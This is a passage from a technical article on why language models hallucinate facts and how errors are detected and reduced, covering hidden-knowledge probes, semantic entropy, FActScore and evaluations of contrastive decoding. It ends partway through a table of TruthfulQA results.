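Recognising a name switches off the refusal, but a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name features weakly, but enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

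This may also help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. The author or field may be familiar enough for the model to start an answer, and it then supplies a plausible title. But the circuit explains only part of the behavior, even in this one model. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activation levels.

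A small study of Polish models shows that a model can recognise a name without describing the person accurately. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models of the Bielik family to describe famous, obscure and invented athletes in one sentence, with 42 athletes in each group. A probe on the models' activations, read before any answer, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was consistently correct about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest, with 11 billion, about 19. These figures exaggerate the failure, because answers that ran into a length limit were also marked down. Under more lenient grading, the figures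 were 6 and 33. A typical error had the right person and sport but added an invented honour, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

### Facts the model has stored but does not produce

A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure what they call hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model encodes but does not express. They define knowledge by ranking. Take all the plausible answers to a question, form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and give each answer a score based on the model. Then:

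K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. It can be, for example, the probability that the model writes the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when shown the answer and asked if it is correct. An internal score can also use hidden states, and here it comes from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with an internal score than with any external one.

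In one example from the paper, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
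| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model will usually write "BMW", yet the probe scores the two correct answers highest. However, the probe's scores are so low that a detector that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six candidates, including the two correct ones. A probe can therefore be good at ranking the answers to one question but bad at deciding whether a particular answer is true.

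The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The researchers added the reference answer by hand when the model had not produced it. They also kept names in the probe's training questions out of the test, so the probe could not just learn the answers. The internal score beat the best external one by 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. These gaps are relative, so 40% could mean a K of 0.7 against 0.5 for the best external score. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, found a gap of 12.5%.

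For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model did not write it in any of the samples. Drawing more samples would help little with such questions, because the model has almost no chance of producing the right answer.

These are small models by current standards. Researchers can't read the hidden states of closed models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested only behaviour. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing word. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four questions about it correctly without the passage, two in each direction. It might have to say where the band Oasis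 played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. Reversed questions were also harder to answer than direct ones, but the two were about equally easy when the model could pick from a list.

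The gap between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. The passage could also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Models probably learn Wikipedia better than any other text, so the finding that nearly everything is stored doesn't necessarily extend to local court cases or a company's refund policy. Still, the multiple-choice result is hard to explain if the facts are absent.

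### When a stronger association wins

Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" in many documents. A model can use that link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but also to write, wrongly, that he was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues call the second case an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no such link to use. In their example, it knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland.

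To sort real errors into these groups, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name to the later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They labelled an error associated, meaning it depended heavily on the name, if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

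They then compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt. In the unassociated errors these states resemble one another, because little information about the person has arrived and what remains mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. They form a cluster of their own. In correct answers and associated errors, the name has changed the state a great deal, and the two groups largely overlap. Training a probe on these states gives the following results for Llama, next to two simpler signals:

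| Signal | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe seems to detect whether the model is drawing on stored information about the subject, but it is much less able to detect whether that information supports the answer. Some of the overlap follows from the method, since the researchers chose associated errors for their dependence on the name. They acknowledge this for attention, but point out that disturbing the hidden states directly gives the same pattern. An AUROC of 0.69 is also better than chance, so there is still a weak signal.

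Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. These errors also tend to come with high confidence, so unlike confabulations, they probably recur from one sample to the next.

Stronger models make errors that look similar if we examine only their answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because his name appears so often with special relativity. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions whose descriptions fit two scientists except for one fact that rules out one of them. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro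 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with more and less reasoning, and found error rates from 2.5% to 37%.

They also asked the model about the decisive fact separately for each candidate. In between 36% and 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had chosen the wrong scientist even though it answered both of these questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to between zero and 3.4%.

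Hu and colleagues explain this by frequency. Under their assumptions, the odds that a model gives the shortcut answer rather than the right one are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occurred in training. One assumption is that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. Their results also contradict the simplest version of the explanation, in which fame alone drives the errors. Models should then do worse when the wrong candidate is the more famous one, but all of them did better. Claude with little reasoning erred on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the links between a person and a particular award, institution or field matter more than fame. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can count those links in the training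 data, and the researchers present their evidence as behavioural.

Strong associations don't always override the prompt, either. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three recent models short texts about ordinary people who share a name with a celebrity, and asked for each person's occupation, age and country according to the text. When the text contradicted the celebrity's details, no model ever gave those details. When the text left the details out and the right label was "cannot determine", one of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did with made-up names. Promising a bonus for every specific label made such answers even more common, a small-scale example of how grading that rewards guessing encourages it. These models follow plain statements in the prompt well, but memory affects their answers when the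 text leaves out a detail, and perhaps also, as with the scientists, when they have to combine the text with something they must recall.

### What each failure leaves to work with

When a model lacks a fact, its internal activity can show this before it answers. Besides their known-name features, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. Probes on the prompt build on signals like this. Training can also use them. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline prompts that led to unassociated errors and keep answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of new prompts of the first kind, but also 29.5% of the prompts it had previously got right. Without suitable training,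 the model may not use the signal. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers, although two thirds of them were about obscure or invented athletes.

When a model stores a fact but fails to state it, the fact can in principle be recovered without an outside source. *Inside-Out* used its probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a small gain for so much computation. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

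Reasoning before answering works better. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly, against at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This is surprising, because the questions need no chain of logic. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes. The first is extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The second is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When the model was given a short list of the facts it had recalled while reasoning, with statements that gave away the answer removed, it gained most of the benefit while answering without reasoning. But the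 model may also invent related facts, and reasoning that contains invented facts more often ends in a wrong answer.

Associated errors provide much less signal for refusal training or detectors to use. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that produce these errors, it declined only 33% of new ones. Hu and colleagues tested several published detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's errors about scientists. Detectors that read hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and those that measure uncertainty reached 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that compared the finished answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but those profiles contained the facts needed to judge the answer.

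## Checking an answer after it has been written

Companies that run chatbots seldom have a text on hand that answers the user's question, so they need other evidence to check a finished answer. They can compare the answer with others from the same model, check its claims against documents, or examine the hidden states the model computed while writing it.

### Asking the same question again

Invented details tend to change from one answer to the next, and *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this to detect them. It compares an answer with 20 more answers to the same prompt, sampled at temperature 1, and gives each sentence of the original answer a score from 0 to 1. In the most accurate of its five versions, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score is the average over all 20. A sentence with a date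 that only two of the extra answers support therefore scores 0.9. The method uses only text, so it also works on closed models.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. When most sentences are wrong, even random flagging finds plenty of errors, so it is more informative to measure how well a method picks out the correct sentences. For this they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of picked sentences that are correct, averaged over strict and loose cut-offs. Random picking scores 27 out of 100, GPT-3's token probabilities score 54, and SelfCheckGPT scores 67.

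The passages average eight sentences, so checking one means generating 20 extra passages and making 160 yes-or-no judgements. With four extra passages instead of 20, the correlation between the method's passage scores and the annotators' falls only from 0.78 to 0.76. A version that needs much less computation looks for words that rarely occur in the extra passages, and its correlation is 0.65.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

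A model can word the same answer in many ways, so comparing the exact text overstates how much its answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their method takes a question and ten sampled answers. Another language model compares pairs of answers and judges whether each implies the other, given the question. If the implication holds both ways, the answers go into the same group, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The output is one number for the question:

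H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of the ten answers that fall into group c. This version is for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The standard version weights the answers by those probabilities and performs about equally well.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened, and five answers mean 1931, three mean 1932 and two mean 1935. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each share p adds −p ln p to the entropy, so the three add 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, for a total of about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

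| Years given in ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1931 ten times | 0 |
| 1931 nine times, 1932 once | 0.33 |
| 1931 five times, 1932 three times, 1935 twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

If the bridge really opened in 1932, the first row contains ten wrong answers with an entropy of 0. Ten correct answers would also have an entropy of 0, so no cut-off can accept the correct set and reject the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method only for confabulations.

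The grouping can also go wrong when every answer is right. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

The original experiment used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple arithmetic. For each question, the researchers graded one answer sampled at low temperature, then used ten answers sampled at temperature 1 to predict whether it was wrong. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states reached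 0.687. A method that shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether the main one is true reached 0.698. This method improved with model size, so the ranking may not hold for much larger models.

The method has to generate ten more answers and compare them with each other. If all ten differ, that means comparing 45 pairs in both directions. Generating the answers alone takes a lot of computation when the model reasons for thousands of tokens before each one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra answers by training a probe to predict the entropy from hidden states.

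### How often errors repeat

The value of these methods depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. A model can repeat a mistake even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy to questions the same model can answer correctly under a different prompt.

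Semantic entropy still works fairly well on trivia for newer small models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, 0.82 for Ministral 8B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. But the Qwen results show the problem with repeated errors, because a large share of the model's answers, both correct and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero.

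Other tests give much lower figures. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for the best run of its own detector, which combines 31 signals. The comparison may overstate BEACON's advantage, because researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune the older ones. Even so, the gap between 0.595 and 0.88 is too large for any single AUROC to represent how well semantic entropy performs in general.

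*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers in which the model's confidence was at least 0.95. Agreement across samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, hardly better than guessing, partly because answers given with such confidence rarely vary. But confident errors are also the most important ones for sampling to catch, and more than 68% of one class of them survived ten resamplings. The spread of the model's final next-token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, and needs no extra samples, so even at 95% confidence, how the model divides the remaining 5% carries some information.

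### Checking each claim against a source

Checking an answer against an outside text can catch an error that the model repeats every time. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation with the annotators' scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and each sentence needed one comparison instead of 20.

A sentence is often too large a unit to check. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their metric, *FActScore*, therefore splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It checks each fact against a chosen source and calculates the share that the source supports.

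The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the facts against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These scores are for 2023 systems and are now of historical interest. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, and human checking cost $4 per biography, which is why the method needed automating.

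The automatic version retrieves passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its estimates of a system's overall score were within 2% of the human ones. Its judgment of a single fact, such as a date, can be less reliable than this suggests, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out in the overall score.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something that it should have if it were true, such as the actor Kang Ji-hwan's donations to charity. Five were subjective statements, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. FActScore also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong date of death lowers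 the score as much as a wrong hobby. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and the same assumptions.

More recent work tries to reduce both the computation that checking requires and its dependence on how the answer is split. *ElementCheck* (2026) cites evidence that the way a checker divides a text affects its verdicts, and that fine-grained checking takes a lot of computation for long texts. It keeps each sentence whole and uses the factual elements in it to guide the check. *EAVer* (2026) uses a single agent for the whole process. The agent splits an answer into claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups them by the person or thing they concern. It searches only if a group contains a claim with medium or low confidence, and one search can serve the whole group. The answers in its corpus of 1,447 worked examples average about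 13 claims each, with far fewer searches than claims.

Skipping lookups brings back part of the problem with sampling. If the agent is highly confident about everything in the group, including a popular myth, it accepts the myth without looking anything up.

### Probes that read the finished answer

A probe can also estimate from a hidden state whether a finished answer is correct. It takes as little compute to run as a probe on the prompt, but it must be trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

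*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, found that the signal probes use to detect errors is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. In a reply such as "The bridge opened in 1932, after four years of work", a probe should read the hidden state at "1932" rather than at the end of the sentence. Probes that read the answer tokens detected errors much better. But they often failed on tasks unlike those in their training data, so a probe trained on trivia might be of little use for arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models carry several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

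A year later, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, questioned how well such probes work on realistic text. They started from an earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network that reads the last token of a statement. Its training data included false statements made by swapping in random values, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues reproduced the original results, then made the task harder. They first chose false values that the model itself found plausible, then replaced the templated statements with the models' own answers to trivia questions, graded by GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average accuracy at the best layer, where guessing would get about 50%.

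| Statements in the test | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with random false values | 83% | 71% |
| Templates with plausible false values | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

Adjusting the cut-off did not significantly improve the results. Servedio and colleagues conclude that these probes are inadequate for judging answers in real use, though they accept that hidden states contain some information about truth.

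The accuracy in the last row is low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They asked the model each question ten times and kept those it got right about half the time. Detecting that a question is easy or hopeless therefore adds almost nothing to a probe's accuracy, which depends on separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Most test sets contain many easy and hopeless questions, so a probe can score well on them with less information about the answer. Accuracy on a company's ordinary traffic would probably be higher than 59%, but some of it would come from detecting how difficult the questions are.

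These results don't refute Orgad and colleagues, because the probe read the last token rather than the tokens that state the answer. Both models are old and small. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in other models is also hard to reconcile with the view that hidden states hold almost no information about individual answers. A direct test would probe the answer tokens on the half-right questions that Servedio and colleagues selected. The two papers do agree that a probe's accuracy on the data used to develop it is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data.

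### What to do with a doubtful answer

The simplest use of a detector is to withhold answers that score badly. Farquhar and colleagues showed that refusing to answer the questions with the highest entropy raises accuracy on the rest. But a hospital or a law firm may need the error rate to stay below a fixed level, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an entropy of zero and nine of those 60 are wrong. Withholding the other 40 leaves an error rate of 15%, and because the remaining answers all have the same entropy, it can't be used to choose which of them to withhold next.

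Phillips and colleagues found such a floor on the error rate in practice. On biomedical questions, no entropy-based method could bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% while still answering a useful share of the questions. When they set the cut-off on one set of questions to reach a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Adding the score of a probe trained to predict correctness from the prompt lowered the floor and brought the results closer to the target. The combination was less reliable on medical exam questions, their hardest set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy helped little.

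Another option is to sample several answers and return the most common one. For the bridge, this gives 1931, which is wrong, and the user no longer sees that half of the answers disagreed. Orgad and colleagues instead used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. The probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model usually gave the same wrong one. However, the similar procedure in *Inside-Out* gained less than three percentage points.

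The model can also revise its answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to do this without new evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points, but it also made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong. For both figures to hold, fewer than 63% of the first answers can have been correct, which left many errors to fix. A model that started at 90% accuracy and lost correct answers at the same rate would drop about 17 points and regain at most 10. Revising every answer may therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one. Zhang also tested revising only when signals from the first answer suggested it, which worked better than a fixed policy for all answers in some settings and worse in others.

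School mathematics is also a favourable case because a model can redo a calculation, whereas it can't work out a forgotten birthday by trying again. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which revision without outside information often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. One obstacle is that models overlook errors in their own text that they would correct if someone else had supplied them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot, and a follow-up prompt as short as "Wait" can reduce it.

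Noticing an error and fixing it are also separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Improving a model's ability to detect errors therefore may not improve its revised answers.

Revision works better when it draws on something outside the model, such as a search result or the output of a program. A claim checker can supply this outside evidence, and the easiest edit is to delete whatever it finds unsupported. In the FActScore test, that would have cut a typical ChatGPT biography from 35 facts to 20. The shorter text would score 100%, because FActScore doesn't count omissions, but it might no longer include the date the reader was looking for. Correcting a wrong date is more useful than deleting it, but riskier,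 because it depends on finding the right page. If the search returns a page about someone else with the same name, the rewrite can replace a correct date with a wrong one and cite a source for it.

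## Contrastive decoding and other corrections made word by word

Decoding-time methods are meant to prevent errors, such as a wrong year, as the model writes, rather than repair them in the finished answer. They need the model's logits or hidden states at every step, so researchers mostly test them on open models. The best known, contrastive decoding, makes a second, weaker prediction at each step and subtracts part of it from the main one.

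### Subtracting a weaker prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". Sydney is the more famous city, so a model may give it a higher logit than Canberra even if it has stored the right answer. This would be an associated error, the kind that detectors find hardest to catch. A weaker model will probably favour Sydney by an even wider margin, and contrastive decoding makes use of that difference. It calls the weaker prediction the amateur and computes a new logit for each token:

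z_new = (1 + α) · z_main − α · z_amateur

The number α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1, the new logit is twice the main logit minus the amateur's.

| Token | Main logit | Amateur logit | New logit (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2 × 4.0 − 3.5 = 4.5 |
| Canberra | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 × 3.5 − 1.5 = 5.5 |

Greedy decoding now picks Canberra. If these are the only two candidates, Canberra's probability rises from 38% to 73%. Sydney leads by 0.5 in the main prediction and by 2.0 in the amateur's, so its lead after the correction is 0.5 − 1.5α. Any α above one third makes this lead negative and changes the answer.

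This calculation does not depend on which city is the capital. If the user had asked for Australia's largest city and the logits were the same, the subtraction would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The method therefore helps only if the answers that the amateur scores relatively higher than the expert does are usually wrong.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense. Imagine that the token "seventeen" has a main logit of 0 and an amateur logit of −6. Its new logit is 6.0, higher than Canberra's. To prevent this, contrastive methods add a plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if

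p_main(token) ≥ β · p_main(most probable token)

With β set to 0.1, a common value, Canberra stays because it has 61% of Sydney's probability, and "seventeen" drops out because it has less than 2% of it.

The constraint also keeps the subtraction from overturning easy choices. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *DoLa* that when a model is almost certain of a token, both predictions may favour it about equally, so the subtraction gives it a low score. With β at 0.1, if one token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can pass the constraint, and that token is chosen whatever the amateur's logits are.

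### Where the weaker prediction comes from

Li and colleagues introduced the original method in 2022, using a small model as the amateur and a large one as the main model. It was meant to stop long, open-ended texts from repeating themselves or drifting off topic. The two models must share a vocabulary, which makes suitable pairs hard to find. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found an amateur for only two of their five models in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024). Most later versions therefore produce the amateur prediction by weakening the main model or its input.

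| Amateur prediction | What the subtraction should remove |
|---|---|
| A smaller model | Mistakes to which the smaller model is more prone |
| Early layers of the same model (DoLa) | Plausible words that rank high before later layers add facts |
| The same model with some layers skipped | Fluent output based on a poor reading of the prompt |
| The prompt without its document (context-aware decoding) | Answers from memory that ignore the document |
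| A corrupted image (visual contrastive decoding) | Objects that are common in such scenes but absent from this one |

DoLa applies the model's output layer to the hidden state of an early layer, as if the model ended there, and subtracts the resulting prediction from the final one. In Chuang and colleagues' example, Seattle has a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of Olympia, the capital of Washington State, rises in the later layers, so the subtraction favours Olympia. At each token, DoLa compares several early layers with the last and uses the one whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. The researchers had noticed that LLaMA 7B's predictions for words such as "was" and "the" were settled by the middle layers, but its predictions for names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", kept changing until the last few.

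DoLa subtracts the early layer's log-probability from the final layer's, with equal weights. Under greedy decoding, the formula above approaches this rule as α becomes very large. Among the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint, DoLa picks the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor since the early layer, even if another token is much more probable.

Context-aware decoding is meant to keep answers faithful to a document in the prompt. It predicts each word with and without the document, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Suppose a model remembers that a bridge opened in 1932, but the user's article gives 1931. Removing the article makes 1932 more probable, so the subtraction pushes the answer towards 1931, even if the article is wrong. *Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) uses a cruder version that hides 70% of the prompt's tokens at random. If a prompt mentions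 a mouldy banana and the word "mouldy" is hidden, the model will tend to call the banana yellow. Subtracting that prediction makes "brown" more likely.

Several methods do the same for models that read images as well as text. Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding instead puts a misleading instruction before the question. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that the model's early layers rank as least important.

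### Tests on images

Vision-language models often mention objects that are not in the picture, and the papers on the three image methods reported clear improvements on this problem. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the improvements have other causes. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which should be answered "Yes". With greedy decoding, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of one set of these questions, and its accuracy was 87.1%. Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "Yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, the method raised that share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

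This happens because the amateur, which is the model given an image full of noise, mostly answers "No", and subtracting a preference for "No" adds a preference for "Yes". This improves the score whenever the model already answers "No" too often. Yin and colleagues confirmed this with two sham methods that only push the model towards "Yes". Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave an accuracy of 87.6% on the first set, and changing near-ties to "Yes" gave 89.6%, which is better than visual contrastive decoding.

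Their other explanation is the plausibility constraint. When asked whether an image showed a mobile phone, LLaVA gave the correct "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling gets this question wrong about one time in eleven. But 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers "No", as in greedy decoding. A contrastive method that includes the constraint will therefore beat ordinary sampling even if the subtraction does nothing.

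Yin and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling. On one set of questions, visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA's accuracy by 2.8 points, and the constraint alone raised it by 1.6. On two harder sets, the full method raised accuracy by 1.4 and 1.3 points, and the constraint alone raised it by 1.3 and 1.2.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to free descriptions. They asked three models to describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned at least one object not in the photograph.

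| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

All three models did worse with visual contrastive decoding, which includes the constraint, than with the constraint alone. The subtraction seems to have cancelled much of the constraint's benefit. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction for LLaVA with random noise of about the same size, the rate was 51.4%. Yin and colleagues also found that captions mentioned more absent objects when they added visual contrastive decoding to greedy decoding, although they used a different set-up and their rates were much lower overall.

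Bendre and colleagues then examined LLaVA's logits on 9,000 POPE questions to find out why. A correction can fix false "Yes" answers without harming correct ones only if it affects the two differently. Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes". The average push was 3.3 for false answers and 3.6 for correct ones, and its size distinguished the two groups hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Adding the same number to the logit for every question, regardless of the image, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, which was higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods.

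A probe on LLaVA's hidden states could detect whether an object was present from about the eighth layer. But the amateur's hidden states contained much of the same information, so the subtraction mostly cancelled it. The whole approach has this weakness, because when both predictions are right or wrong in the same way, subtracting one from the other leaves little difference to guide the choice of word.

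The image results are strong evidence about those three methods, although the counts of absent objects cover only 80 kinds of object and the analysis of logits covers a single model. The results don't settle whether contrastive decoding works for text. The amateurs are different there, and researchers more often compare against greedy decoding, which a method that only imitates greedy decoding can't beat.

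### Tests on text

The early evidence for DoLa came mostly from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Graders mark whether each written answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a method can change the scores by making the model decline to answer more or less often. The figures below for the older LLaMA 33B come from Chuang and colleagues, and those for the chat model Llama 3.1 8B come from *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The two groups used different graders, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

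| Model and decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B, ordinary | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% |
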